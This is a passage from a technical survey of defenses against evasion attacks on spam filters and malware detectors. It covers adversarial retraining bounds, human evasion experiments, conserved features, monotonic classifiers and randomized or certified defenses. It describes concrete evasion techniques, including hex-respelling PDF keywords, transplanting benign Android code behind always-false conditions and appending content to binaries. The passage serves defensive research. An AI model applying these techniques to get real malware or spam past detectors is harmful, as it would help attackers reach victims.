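Li and colleagues proved that RAD's final training objective is an upper bound on the lowest loss any classifier of the chosen type could achieve under attack. More usefully, their proof also shows that the classifier RAD returns has a loss under attack no greater than that objective.

When the loop ends, the training set already contains every attacker's best reply to the final classifier. The objective adds the loss on those replies to the loss on the original malicious examples and on replies to earlier classifiers. No loss is negative, so the total is at least the loss on the best replies. Suppose one spam email has a loss of 0 in its original form, 0.3 in a disguise that beat an earlier filter, and 0.6 in the best disguise against the final one. RAD's objective includes 0.9 for this spammer, whose actual attack causes a loss of 0.6.

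The bound applies only to the training emails, and it is weak if the final objective is large. It also requires the defender to keep every added example at full weight, so the proof no longer holds if the defender removes old disguises or reduces their weight to restore the original balance between spam and legitimate email.

Step 2 also has to find the attacker's true best reply, which is NP-hard for many attack models. Li and colleagues give a weaker, probabilistic bound for their random search, with an extra term for the chance that it misses the best reply. A linear filter with binary features doesn't need this search under the cost function in their main experiments. That cost depends only on how many features change, so the defender can sort the features by how much the attacker gains from changing each one, then check each possible number of changes. For more complicated costs, *Evading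 classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) uses a graph-based method that finds valid attacks of provably minimal cost.

Even with an exact search, the bound covers only the attacker's reply that the model predicts. If the predicted spammer makes three changes and barely gets through, a real one who makes five may get a lower score with an email that RAD never added. This doesn't matter if the filter blocks every version within the spammer's cost limit, since the spammer then has nothing useful to send. But the defender must still know the limit and the cost of each change. When a NeurIPS reviewer asked how to find a realistic limit, Li and Vorobeychik answered that it was an open question, because nobody yet knew how the response to spam depends on its wording.

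Li and colleagues tested RAD when the defender misjudges the attacker's cost function. They trained it with one cost function, then attacked it with simulated spammers that had different ones, including one that assigned a low cost to substitutions. RAD still defended well on Enron. This is encouraging, but the simulated spammers were still optimising a formula.

### What 265 people did

In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to try to evade an email filter. Together, the participants completed 482 tasks. In each task, a participant had 20 attempts to rewrite one of ten spam or phishing emails so that it passed a naive Bayes filter that used 500 words as features. After each attempt, the participant learned whether the filter had blocked the email and, if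 not, how many points it had earned. Emails closer to the original earned more points, and the best score determined a payment of $1 to $5.

In half of the conditions, Ke and colleagues reversed the filter's output at random 10% of the time. They also used two scoring rules. One penalised every changed feature, and the other didn't penalise swaps between synonyms or between words that differed by one or two letters. The table gives the average scores, rescaled so that tasks of different difficulty are comparable.

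| Filter | Every change penalised | Substitutions not penalised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate verdicts | 24.02 | 30.06 | 26.87 |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 19.98 | 20.58 | 20.29 |

The experiment tests whether people minimise a cost when their pay depends on it, and the participants did so poorly. The filter blocked 77% of attempts even when its verdicts were accurate. Participants got better at passing the filter with practice, but the emails that passed showed little sign of getting closer to the originals. Participants weren't told the scoring rule and had to infer it from their points, much as a spammer has to infer from sales which changes do harm. The experiment can't measure how much real spammers lose by changing their emails, because the scoring rule set the costs.

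Synonyms made up less than 3% of the edits, while substitutions of one or two letters made up more than 45%. Some of these were coincidental, since many unrelated words differ by only a letter or two, but over 22% of the two-letter substitutions produced something that wasn't in the dictionary. A designer who merges features should therefore worry more about misspellings than about synonyms.

Emails were harder to disguise when the filter used more of their words as features. In a regression on the attempts with random reversals, covering another 10% of an email's words roughly doubled the odds that the filter would block an attempt. This supports Li and Vorobeychik's warning about using too few features, although the estimate comes from only ten emails, which may have differed in other ways.

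The random reversals confused people, and 82% of attempts were blocked. Each reversal also made later attempts less likely to succeed. But participants had only 20 attempts, too few to average out the noise as Lowd and Meek expected a spammer to do. Reversing 10% of verdicts would block about a tenth of legitimate email, far too much for a real filter.

Ke and colleagues then trained a model to predict how a participant would edit each feature. It was over 97% accurate in cross-validation, but most of the 500 features probably stay the same between attempts, which would make high accuracy easy to reach. It also predicted average scores of 29.94 with accurate verdicts and 20.75 with reversals, fairly close to the actual averages.

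Li and colleagues used this model in RAD in place of the optimising attacker. The retrained filter caught many more of the participants' actual emails than an ordinary support vector machine did, which shows that RAD can learn from a model of human behaviour. However, the participants had written those emails to get past the earlier filter, and nobody asked them to attack the retrained one, so the test does not show that RAD can withstand people who adapt.

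The participants did much less damage than the computed attacks, so Li and colleagues think automated attacks probably overstate the risk in many settings. That may be true when the attackers are amateurs with 20 attempts and a few dollars at stake, but a spammer who sends millions of messages has a much better reason to automate the search.

### The loop and adversarial training

Adversarial training for neural networks also alternates between attacking a model and training on the results. It usually creates new attacks between small updates to the weights, whereas RAD finishes training before each attack and keeps every attack it has added. Li and Vorobeychik point out that mixing attacks and updates loses RAD's guarantee, particularly if the altered examples replace the originals. An attack that works on a half-trained model may not be the best one against the finished model, and the procedure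 doesn't check for better ones. Li and Vorobeychik also say that retraining only once on simulated attacks adds little robustness.

For malware and other tabular data, defenders often use decision trees. These don't learn through small updates to weights, so defenders have to retrain them in rounds, as Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph did with tree ensembles in 2015, before RAD. Some attacks still got past the adversarially trained random forest in Gimenez and colleagues' tests. Under RAD's rule, the defender would add those attacks to the training set, retrain, and attack again until nothing new appeared. Even then, the bound would cover only the attacks that the defender's tools can generate.

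Those tools may also produce the wrong kind of attack. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) argues that Stackelberg defences and iterative retraining both rely on altered feature values, which are a poor substitute for attacks that alter real files (realizable attacks). How much this matters depends on the detector. *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that retraining on altered feature values protected PDF detectors based on a file's content against realizable attacks, but failed to protect those based on its structure.

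## Can a defender rely on features that attackers cannot change?

A spammer can misspell almost any word and leave the email readable, but a malware author who deletes the wrong object from a file may stop the malware from working. A defender can try to exploit this by building the detector around features that the malware needs. The defence's success depends on how hard it is for an attacker to build a working file with the changed feature values.

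### From feature values to a working file

A detector turns a file $z$ into a list of features $\varphi(z)$. A realizable attack needs a new file $z'$ that has the feature values the attacker wants and still works as malware, and such a file may not exist. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (the final version of *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion*) that adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so an attacker can't simply add an object and shrink the file at the same time.

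*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must have a way to alter the file. The altered file must still do what the original did, look ordinary to someone who inspects it, and survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting these conditions usually changes more than the attacker intended. To add a call to a harmless function, for example, the attacker may also have to add its parameters and the libraries it depends on. If $\delta$ is the intended change and $\eta$ stands for these side effects, then

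$$\varphi(z') = \varphi(z) + \delta + \eta$$

Suppose the harmless function has a weight of −1 and brings along two features with weights of +0.3 each. Adding it lowers the score by only 0.4. Side effects can also help the attacker, and they generally cannot be calculated in advance for every file.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working attack can exist only if some change in feature values, within the limits that real files impose, fools the classifier. A detector that resists all such changes therefore resists every working attack. These limits are hard to find. The number of changes is a poor guide, because an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing without harming the malware, while removing one JavaScript tag from a PDF may break it.

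### Attacking PDF detectors with real files

Tong and colleagues tested how much this matters on four PDF detectors, all support vector machines with curved boundaries. Two of them, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, classify a file by its structure. Their features record which structural paths a PDF contains, where a path is the chain of references from the root of the document to an object. For instance, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which classifies a file by its content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. One version uses the actual values, and the other uses only whether each value is zero.

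The main attack was EvadeML, a tool by Xu, Qi and Evans that edits PDF files directly:

1. Make 48 variants of a malicious PDF by randomly deleting, inserting and swapping objects, using benign PDFs as a source of new ones.
2. Open each variant in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what the file does, to check that it is still malicious. Get the detector's score for it as well.
3. Select the most promising variants, alter them again, and repeat for up to 20 generations.

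The attacker needs the detector's scores but not its weights. Because the search runs afresh against each detector, it can adapt to a defence.

Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors with the retraining loop from the last section, limiting the number of rounds. One version of the loop used EvadeML on 40 malicious PDFs. The other changed only feature values and penalised the attacker for larger changes. The table shows, for each detector, how many of 100 other malicious PDFs EvadeML failed to get past it.

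| Detector | Features | Original | Retrained on EvadeML's files | Retrained on changed feature values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 16 | 96 | 62 |
| Hidost | 961 | 2 | 98 | 70 |
| PDFRate, actual values | 135 | 2 | 96 | 100 |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 135 | 100 | not needed | 100 |

About a third of the attacks still worked against the structural detectors after retraining on feature values. Hidost merges similar paths, partly to make evasion harder, but its original version did worse than SL2013.

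PDFRate's jump from 2 to 100 when it recorded only whether features were present, ignoring their values, surprised Tong and colleagues. A likely reason is that an attacker can keep raising a count by adding copies of an object, but extra copies don't change a feature that records only the object's presence.

After retraining on feature values, Hidost also caught noticeably less unaltered malware at false-positive rates below 1%, as did PDFRate with actual values at rates below about 1.5%. Retraining on EvadeML's files caused almost no such loss. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes large increases in false positives as a known problem with retraining on adversarial examples. Its remedy is to measure changes to the tree of objects in a PDF and train only against small ones.

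### Finding what the malware needs

A conserved feature is one that an attacker cannot change without destroying the malicious function. Tong and colleagues looked for such features by breaking malicious PDFs on purpose:

1. Delete one object at a time, rebuild the file, and open it in the sandbox. If the file still behaves maliciously, the matching feature is not conserved.
2. Replace each remaining object with one from a benign PDF and test the file again. If it is still malicious, that feature is not conserved either.
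3. Do the same for other malicious PDFs and combine the results. Discard a feature, along with any that depend on it, if at least three times as many files can do without it as need it.

The third step makes the final list looser than the definition, because a feature stays on the list if ten files need it and 25 others don't.

This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the zero-or-not version of PDFRate. Some, such as /Names/JavaScript, lead to JavaScript. Others, such as /Pages, also occur in ordinary PDFs, so they do little to separate malicious files from benign ones, and ordinary feature selection is unlikely to choose them. When Tong and colleagues used an L1 penalty to cut SL2013 to eight features, only three of those were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade. The model included all eight conserved features only when the penalty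 was weak enough to keep 510 features.

They then repeated the retraining on feature values, but did not let the simulated attacker change any conserved feature. SL2013 now withstood 87 of the 100 attacks instead of 62, and Hidost withstood all 100 instead of 70. The classifiers also regained most of the accuracy on unaltered files that they had lost in the earlier retraining. This is probably because the unrestricted attacker had been deleting the objects that make a PDF malicious. Retraining on those examples teaches the classifier to flag combinations of feature values that no working malware could have and that may look much like those of benign files.

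However, the results were sensitive to exactly which features were fixed. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, SL2013 improved to 100, but Hidost fell to 53, which is worse than with no fixed features. They do not explain the difference, and a designer could not have predicted it from the lists, which are nearly the same for the two detectors.

A detector that uses only the conserved features is not accurate enough. A detector limited to the eight conserved features of SL2013 stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of unaltered malware at a false-positive rate of 4%. A detector that checked only whether a PDF contains JavaScript missed 14% at the same rate. On a mail server that checks 10,000 legitimate PDFs a day, either detector would wrongly block about 400 of them.

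### How attackers got around conserved features

EvadeML both trained and tested some of these detectors, so Tong and colleagues tried other attacks as well:

| Attack | Detectors retrained on EvadeML's files | Detectors retrained on changed feature values |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry+: add content so that the file resembles a benign PDF | PDFRate with actual values mostly failed | Stayed robust |
| MalGAN: a neural network chooses features to add | Stopped none of the attacks in most cases | Stopped all of them with conserved features fixed |
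| Reverse mimicry: put a malicious script in a benign PDF | Mostly failed | Did better, but some attacks still succeeded |
| Respelled keywords | PDFRate with actual values stopped 30% | PDFRate stopped 98% to 100% |

EvadeML could not evade the original zero-or-not PDFRate, so that classifier counts as retrained here. Training against one attack tool, even a powerful one, protected mainly against that tool, while training against changed feature values protected much better against other attacks. MalGAN produces feature values rather than files, but it only adds features, and Tong and colleagues consider those additions easy to make in a real PDF.

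The last two attacks show how an attacker can change a supposedly conserved feature. The PDF standard allows any character in a keyword to be written as a numeric code, so "/JS" can be written "/#4a#53". A PDF reader treats the two spellings alike, but the copy of PDFRate in these tests didn't recognise the second. After the attack respelled a few keywords, the version that used only conserved features went from perfect protection to none. Reverse mimicry placed JavaScript at structural paths too rare to be on the lists of SL2013 and Hidost.

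In both cases the malware kept its script and lost only the feature that was supposed to reveal it. The search for conserved features deleted and replaced objects, which could not uncover this weakness. A feature is conserved only against the changes the defender has tried, and only if the detector reads the file the same way as the program that opens it.

The retrained detectors held up better because they also used many other features. But neither the respelling attack nor reverse mimicry used any information about the detector. An attack that respelled the keywords and then ran EvadeML's search on the remaining features would be a harder test, but Tong and colleagues do not report one.

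### When a malicious file can look just like a benign one

A detector's features may not include anything that malware needs but benign files lack. In *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017) distinguish this problem from a badly trained classifier. Suppose a detector counts the fonts in a file, and malicious files have none while benign files usually have three. If an attacker adds 50 fonts, more than any benign file has, retraining can make the detector flag such files. If the attacker adds three, the detector can't distinguish the file from a benign one, even after retraining.

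Let $f^*$ be the best possible classifier for unaltered files and $f'$ the best for files after the attack. Write $E$ for the error rate without the attack and $E_a$ for the error rate with it. The damage then splits into two parts:

$$E_a(f^*) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E_a(f') - E(f^*)}_{\text{due to the features}} + \underbrace{E_a(f^*) - E_a(f')}_{\text{due to the learning}}$$

If an attack raises the error from 1% to 45% and the best retrained classifier would reduce it to 20%, the attack has added 44 percentage points of error. Retraining can remove the 25 points due to the learning, but not the 19 due to the features.

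Maiorca and colleagues tested this on 6,635 files in the now obsolete Flash format, a third of them malicious. Their detector counted 14 kinds of structural element, such as frames and fonts, and the use of 4,724 built-in classes and functions. They then kept only the 50 features that differed most in frequency between malicious and benign files. The simulated attacker could only add content. After 100 additions, no support vector machine caught any of the malware at a false-positive rate of 5%. A random forest still caught 40%, but perhaps only because the attack targeted a substitute model and transferred poorly.

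Adding 3,000 attack samples to the training data helped little. To find out why, Maiorca and colleagues measured the overlap between altered malware and benign files with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 for groups that do not overlap and 1 for identical groups. Half the coefficient is an upper limit on the error of the best possible classifier. The table shows how much the attack raised this limit.

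| Additions per file | Ordinary classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.131 |

Evading the retrained classifier made malicious files more similar to benign ones. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the features themselves are vulnerable, because none is both typical of malware and impossible to disguise.

The numbers do not support so strong a conclusion, because they are changes in an upper limit on the error, not in the error itself. The calculation also assumes that both groups vary equally in every feature, so it reflects only the distance between the average malicious file and the average benign one. Maiorca and colleagues attribute the retrained classifiers' good accuracy on unaltered files to the attack samples still being considerably different from benign files. If so, a classifier could in principle tell them apart.

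The poor result has two other possible explanations. The classifier was retrained only once, which Li and Vorobeychik say adds little robustness, and more rounds might have worked better. The selection of 50 features also did not account for the attacker, so it could have removed features that Flash malware needs, much as the L1 penalty removed most of the conserved features from SL2013.

Retraining did help classifiers trained on malware from earlier years detect newer malware. On 787 malicious files from 2016, it raised the detection rate from 69.5% to 85.1% for the curved support vector machine and from 65.7% to 75.0% for the random forest. Maiorca and colleagues suggest that new malware often differs from old malware by small changes like those in the simulated attacks.

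### Working Android apps against a weight cap

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Drebin, the linear Android detector, and the version of it with a cap on every weight. They borrowed a technique called software transplantation, which moves working code from one program to another:

1. Take the 500 features with the most negative weights. For each one, cut out up to five pieces of code that contain it from benign apps, along with everything that code needs to run. Discard any piece whose side effects would make an app look more suspicious overall.
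2. For a given malicious app, rank the pieces by how much they would lower its score, ignoring features the app already has.
3. Choose pieces in that order until the score falls far enough, skipping any that would add more than one new permission or a permission that Android lists as dangerous.
4. Insert the chosen code behind a condition that is always false but that automatic analysis cannot easily recognise as false.

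The transplanted code never runs, so the app behaves as before, but a detector that analyses the code without running it still detects the benign features. The method resembles the best attack on a linear classifier with binary features, except that each change adds a group of features at once.

Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and attacked every malicious test app that a detector had caught. Every altered app they managed to build evaded both detectors, even when the attack had to reach a score well inside the benign range. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than 33 minutes.

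The attack as it stands would not work on every app, because some caused errors in the transplantation software. Pierazzi and colleagues left these apps out of the success rate. They also assumed that the attacker knew all the classifier's weights. They checked that altered apps installed and started in an emulator, but did not test every function.

The cap forced the attacker to add more features, as its designers had intended, but this made little practical difference. One piece of code can supply many features at once, and apps that evaded the capped detector were similar in size and complexity to those that evaded the ordinary one. Hardness of evasion counts each feature separately, so it can greatly overstate how much work such an attacker has to do.

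The cap also seems to have reduced detection substantially here. Before any attack, the ordinary detector caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), and the capped one caught 4,108 (69%). The two may have had different false-positive rates, so the comparison isn't exact, but the drop looks larger than in the original study of the cap.

### Scores that cannot fall when content is added

The Android attack worked entirely by adding features with negative weights. A classifier without negative weights would not have this weakness. More generally, a classifier is monotonic if raising any feature can never lower its score:

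$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \le g(x')$$

where $x \le x'$ means that no feature is lower in $x'$ than in $x$. As in the guarantee of Gimenez and colleagues, an attacker who can only raise features then can't hide malware that the classifier already catches.

For the five-word spam filter in the first section, this means setting the weights of "meeting" and "thanks" to zero, so that adding those words to spam no longer helps it get through. But a legitimate email that contains "cheap", "click" and "meeting" used to score −0.7 and now scores +0.8, so the filter blocks it. Changing the bias from −1.5 to −2.4 would let this email through, but also spam whose only suspicious word is "pills". With no words left that count as evidence of a legitimate email, the filter must either block more legitimate email or let through more spam.

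Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built such a detector for Windows programs. They sorted features by which changes are easy for an attacker:

| Feature | Easy change | Hard change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported library function | Import one the program never uses | Stop importing one the malware needs | Keep |
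| Digital signature | Remove it | Get one from a trusted company | Keep, and never lower the score when it disappears |
| Address of a server the program contacts | Switch to another address | None | Drop |

The researchers kept eight of the 13 feature categories from an earlier detector. They merged the imports a program declares in advance with those it loads while running, because an attacker can easily swap one for the other. Their classifier used boosted decision trees, trained with software that restricts each split so that a higher feature value cannot lower the score.

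A test using more than a million programs measured how well the monotonic detector copes with malware newer than its training data. The detector caught 62% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features, a reduction that reflects both the dropped features and the restriction on the score. This is a large loss in detection of ordinary malware, but an earlier attack on a detector with the same kinds of features needed to change only five features on average.

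Neural networks can be monotonic as well. A typical layer computes $\max(0, Wx + b)$, and if no weight in $W$ is negative, raising an input cannot lower any output. The same is true of a stack of such layers. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) concludes that an attacker can then fool the network only by removing features associated with the malicious class. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) first banned negative weights entirely, then tried softer restrictions to recover accuracy. Softer restrictions lose the full guarantee, because even one negative weight may let an attacker lower the malicious score by adding a feature.

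The idea also suits detectors that watch a program run. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line in the log of a program's actions can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious. Harmless activity therefore can't hide an attack, and the detector never withdraws a warning. Microsoft says attackers routinely add clean features to malware, and it recommends monotonic models as a defence.

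The guarantee holds only if adding content to a file cannot lower any feature value. Gimenez and colleagues note that a histogram of each byte value's share of a file fails this condition, because adding more of one byte reduces the share of all the others. *Mal2GCN* (2021), which applies non-negative weights to a graph of a program's functions, reports that other researchers evaded a non-negative version of the raw-byte network MalConv by appending content, which should have been impossible in theory. The proof for the weights is sound, but a defender also has to check how the detector turns a file into numbers.

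Gimenez and colleagues prove that every robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one with suitable processing of the features. In the extreme case where no attack can change a robust classifier's verdict from malicious to benign, that verdict can serve as the single feature of a monotonic classifier. Requiring classifiers to be monotonic therefore doesn't rule out any good detector in principle, but the theorem doesn't help defenders find suitable features.

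Removing content is the obvious way to attack a monotonic detector. Incer and colleagues accept that a malware author could probably achieve the same effect without a given imported function, and argue only that this takes more work than adding unused imports.

An attacker can also move the malicious code into a benign program, as reverse mimicry does with PDFs. Pierazzi and colleagues considered this for Android and left open whether it would defeat monotonic classifiers. The guarantee doesn't rule it out, because it applies only if the new file keeps all the suspicious features of the old one. For example, Filter B from the second section is monotonic because it has no negative weights. A malicious input with all five features scores 5. If only one of those features belongs to the malicious code, moving that code into a benign file with none of the other four lowers the score to −1.4, and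 the filter classifies the file as benign.

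## Does hiding or randomly dropping features help?

The defences so far choose features and weights that should work even if the attacker knows them. A defender can also try to hide which features are in use, either by keeping the list secret or by using a different random part of it for each email. A classifier that votes over many copies of an input, each with features randomly dropped, can also come with a certificate, which is a proof that changing up to a stated number of features won't alter its decision.

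### Keeping the list secret

In Zhang and colleagues' limited-knowledge tests, the attacker had to imitate the filter's weights but still knew which words it used, so the tests don't measure how much keeping the word list secret would help. It could help quite a lot at first. If a filter uses 100 words out of 500, and a spammer changes words at random from all 500, only one change in five affects the score. Scrambling the ranking of the words had a similar effect in Biggio and colleagues' tests.

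A real spammer wouldn't pick words at random, because the defender probably selected words that separate spam from legitimate email, and anyone can find such words in public collections. An attacker who sees how the filter classifies messages can learn much more. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently learn to imitate the result.

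The attacker trains a substitute of the same type on the filter's verdicts. This task always has a perfect solution, the defender's classifier, even though the defender's own task may not, because some spam looks just like legitimate email. With enough emails, a learning method that gets close to the best available classifier will get as close to the defender's as the attacker likes. In tests on Enron email, the imitation worked for both naive Bayes and support vector machines, but much better for support vector machines. Vorobeychik and Li attribute the difference largely to support vector machines being the more effective learning method.

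The theorem guarantees only that the substitute agrees with the filter on ordinary emails, so the attacker may still not know which features the filter uses. Suppose "cash" and "money" always occur together and the filter uses only "cash". A substitute that relies on "money" gives the same verdict on every ordinary email, but misspelling "money" doesn't change the filter's verdict. The attacker can change both words, or misspell one word at a time in a message that the filter barely blocks to find out which one matters, which takes about one test per word. Lowd and Meek's spammer found good words in much the same way, without the filter's word list.

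Attackers can learn about a classifier even from crude tests. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, simulated attackers who randomly altered malicious examples until the model accepted them, then noted which change had flipped the classification. The attackers learned about as much from 50 examples as from 200. Keeping the feature list secret therefore mostly delays an attacker who can send test messages, and the defender has to choose new features once the old ones become known.

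### Picking a classifier at random

Randomness seems to give the defender a secret that the attacker can't learn in advance. In 2008 Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed adding random noise to a classifier's decision boundary. Vorobeychik and Li studied a defender who picks one of two classifiers at random for each input.

Let $p$ be the probability of using the first classifier, and $\Delta$ the share of ordinary inputs on which the two disagree. An attacker who tailors an email to fool the first classifier succeeds whenever the defender uses that one. If the defender uses the second, Vorobeychik and Li assume that the attack still works with probability $1-\Delta$, so the overall success rate is

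$$p + (1-p)(1-\Delta) = 1 - \Delta + p\Delta$$

Attacking the second classifier succeeds with probability $1 - p\Delta$. The attacker picks whichever attack is more likely to succeed, so the defender's best choice is $p = 1/2$, which gives the attacker a success rate of $1 - \Delta/2$.

This is a weak defence if both classifiers are accurate. Two classifiers with error rates of 5% disagree on at most 10% of inputs, so the attack still works at least 95% of the time. Less accurate classifiers would disagree more and so look safer, but Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend sacrificing accuracy to get this effect.

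The result assumes that an email altered to fool one classifier fools the other as often as the two agree on ordinary email. That may be too pessimistic if the classifiers use different words. Suppose two filters like filter B use different sets of five words, and a spam message contains all ten. If the defender picks a filter at random, deleting four words gets the message past one filter, and so through half the time, while deleting eight gets it past both. Getting half the messages through is a good result for a spammer who sends millions. But a fixed filter that adds the two scores would block the message every time until the spammer had deleted seven words.

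For indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad class of inputs without tailoring each one, Vorobeychik and Li instead say the defender should usually stick to the more accurate classifier. Such an attack does similar damage whichever classifier is in use, so switching to the less accurate one mainly adds errors. They consider spam closer to an indiscriminate attack, and phishing emails written for one victim closer to a targeted one.

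They also split the words in the Enron emails into two sets, trained a classifier on each, and picked between them at random. This made the classifiers harder to imitate, but the advantage faded as the defender trained on more emails, because the two classifiers became more alike. The experiment measured only how well an attacker could imitate the filter, not how many changes an attacker would need to evade it.

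### Dropping features at random

Random feature nullification, which Qinglong Wang and colleagues proposed in 2016 for neural networks that detect malware, sets a random subset of each input's features to zero during both training and testing. The attacker therefore can't know which features will be deleted at test time, whereas training against average deletion produces a fixed classifier.

For a linear classifier, the effect is easy to calculate. If each feature survives with probability $s$, the average score is

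$$b + s\,(w \cdot x)$$

All the weights shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. An attacker who knows the weights deletes the same words as before.

The table shows what happens when filter B drops each word of an email with probability one half. Filter B flags a message if at least two of the filter's five words remain, and the spam originally contains all five.

| Words the spammer deletes | Chance of blocking, nothing dropped | Chance of blocking, random dropping |
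|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 81% |
| 1 | 100% | 69% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

In this case, random dropping only helps the spammer. The defender could retrain the filter to flag a message because of a single word, but the filter would then block more legitimate email. A neural network trained on incomplete inputs should lose less accuracy when features are dropped, although dropping them still discards evidence.

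The attacker also doesn't have to guess the draw, since repeated tests average out the randomness, as Lowd and Meek expected. Sending a hundred copies of an email usually reveals its chance of being blocked to within ten percentage points, and the spammer can then make whichever changes lower that chance the most. An attacker who knows the network doesn't need to send anything, because they can simulate the random draws, average the slope of the score over them, and change the input in the direction that lowers the score. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used this kind of averaging in 2018 to defeat several randomised defences for image classifiers, including one that dropped neurons at random.

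### A random selection of decision trees

A random forest classifies an input by a vote among many decision trees, each of which tests individual features in sequence. Although training is partly random, the trees often rely on the same features. When Yang and Chen trained 100 trees on the SpamBase emails, nine of the 57 features each appeared in at least 80 trees.

Their defence first makes the trees more varied. It penalises a feature if changing it would be likely to turn a malicious verdict into a legitimate one, so that the trees split on a wider range of features. It then groups trees that share vulnerable features into clusters and, for each input, randomly draws a few trees from every cluster to vote. The spam filter used ten clusters and drew five trees from each.

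| | Ordinary random forest | Randomly selected trees |
|---|---|---|
| SpamBase: attacks that succeed with up to 4 changes | 64% | 35% |
| SpamBase: average changes to evade | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Network intrusions: attacks that succeed with up to 3 changes | 95% | 55% |
| Network intrusions: average changes to evade | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The averages are for an attacker who didn't know the trees. The new forest caught nearly as many unaltered attacks as the ordinary one. On the intrusion data, which has only 14 features, evading a forest with the penalty but no random selection took about as many changes as evading the new forest, so most of the benefit there came from training.

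The simulated attacker also handled randomness poorly. It changed features one at a time and recorded the last change before the model accepted the example. With randomly selected trees, the model may accept an example by chance, so the attacker may record a feature that made no difference. Repeating each test would have reduced this problem, but the attacker didn't do this. Even the attacker with complete knowledge used the same procedure on more examples and didn't analyse the trees.

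Yang and Chen also proved a bound that holds whatever the attacker does. Suppose 40 of 50 selected trees vote that an email is spam, and each word can affect at most five of those votes. Changing three words can then flip at most 15 votes, leaving 25, which is still enough to block the email under their rule. The bound is of little use for an ordinary random forest, where a single feature can affect most of the trees, but the same way of counting votes underlies much stronger certificates.

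### A vote with a proof

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, made random deletion into a defence with a certificate:

1. Keep $k$ of the input's $d$ features, chosen at random, and replace the rest with a blank symbol.
2. Classify what remains with a model that has trained on inputs reduced in this way.
3. Repeat with many random choices and return the label that wins the most votes.

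Suppose an attacker changes $\rho$ features. If the $k$ kept features include none of them, the reduced copy of the altered input is identical to the reduced copy of the original, so the model gives both the same label. The attacker can affect a vote only if the kept set touches a changed feature. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ possible kept sets, and $\binom{d-\rho}{k}$ of them avoid every change, so the probability of touching one is

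$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

The expected share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most $\Delta$. With two classes, a label keeps its majority if its original share was above $0.5 + \Delta$. The table gives figures for a defender who keeps ten of 100 features.

| Features changed | Chance of touching a change | Share of votes the label needs |
|---|---|---|
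| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.191 | 0.691 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.773 |
| 4 | 0.348 | 0.848 |
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.916 |
| 6 | 0.478 | 0.978 |
| 7 | 0.533 | 1.033 |

This classifier can never certify more than six changes, even when every vote goes to the same label. Keeping fewer features raises the limit because each kept set is less likely to include a changed feature, but it also gives the model less evidence.

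The proof holds however the attacker picks the changes and whatever values they choose. Averaging over the random choices doesn't help the attacker, because the bound already applies to the average.

There are far too many kept sets to try them all, so Levine and Feizi classify 1,000 random copies to find the most common label and another 10,000 to estimate the share of copies that receive it. If 8,000 of the 10,000 are classified as spam, the true share is above 0.79 with 95% confidence, which is enough to certify three changes but not four. Because the share is estimated from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

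The blank symbol matters for accuracy, although the proof would work without it. If hidden features were set to zero, the model couldn't distinguish an absent word from a hidden one. Levine and Feizi encode a pixel of brightness $s$ as $(s, 1-s)$ and a hidden pixel as $(0, 0)$. For word features, a present word becomes $(1, 0)$, an absent word $(0, 1)$ and a hidden word $(0, 0)$. An earlier scheme replaced hidden pixels with random values, which the model couldn't distinguish from genuine ones. Its median certificate on MNIST was four pixels, half of what blanking achieved.

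The next table lists the settings with the largest median certificates, where misclassified images are counted as having no certificate. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

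The defence lowers accuracy slightly on MNIST but substantially on photographs. Without it, the same kinds of network reached 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and about 76% on ImageNet.

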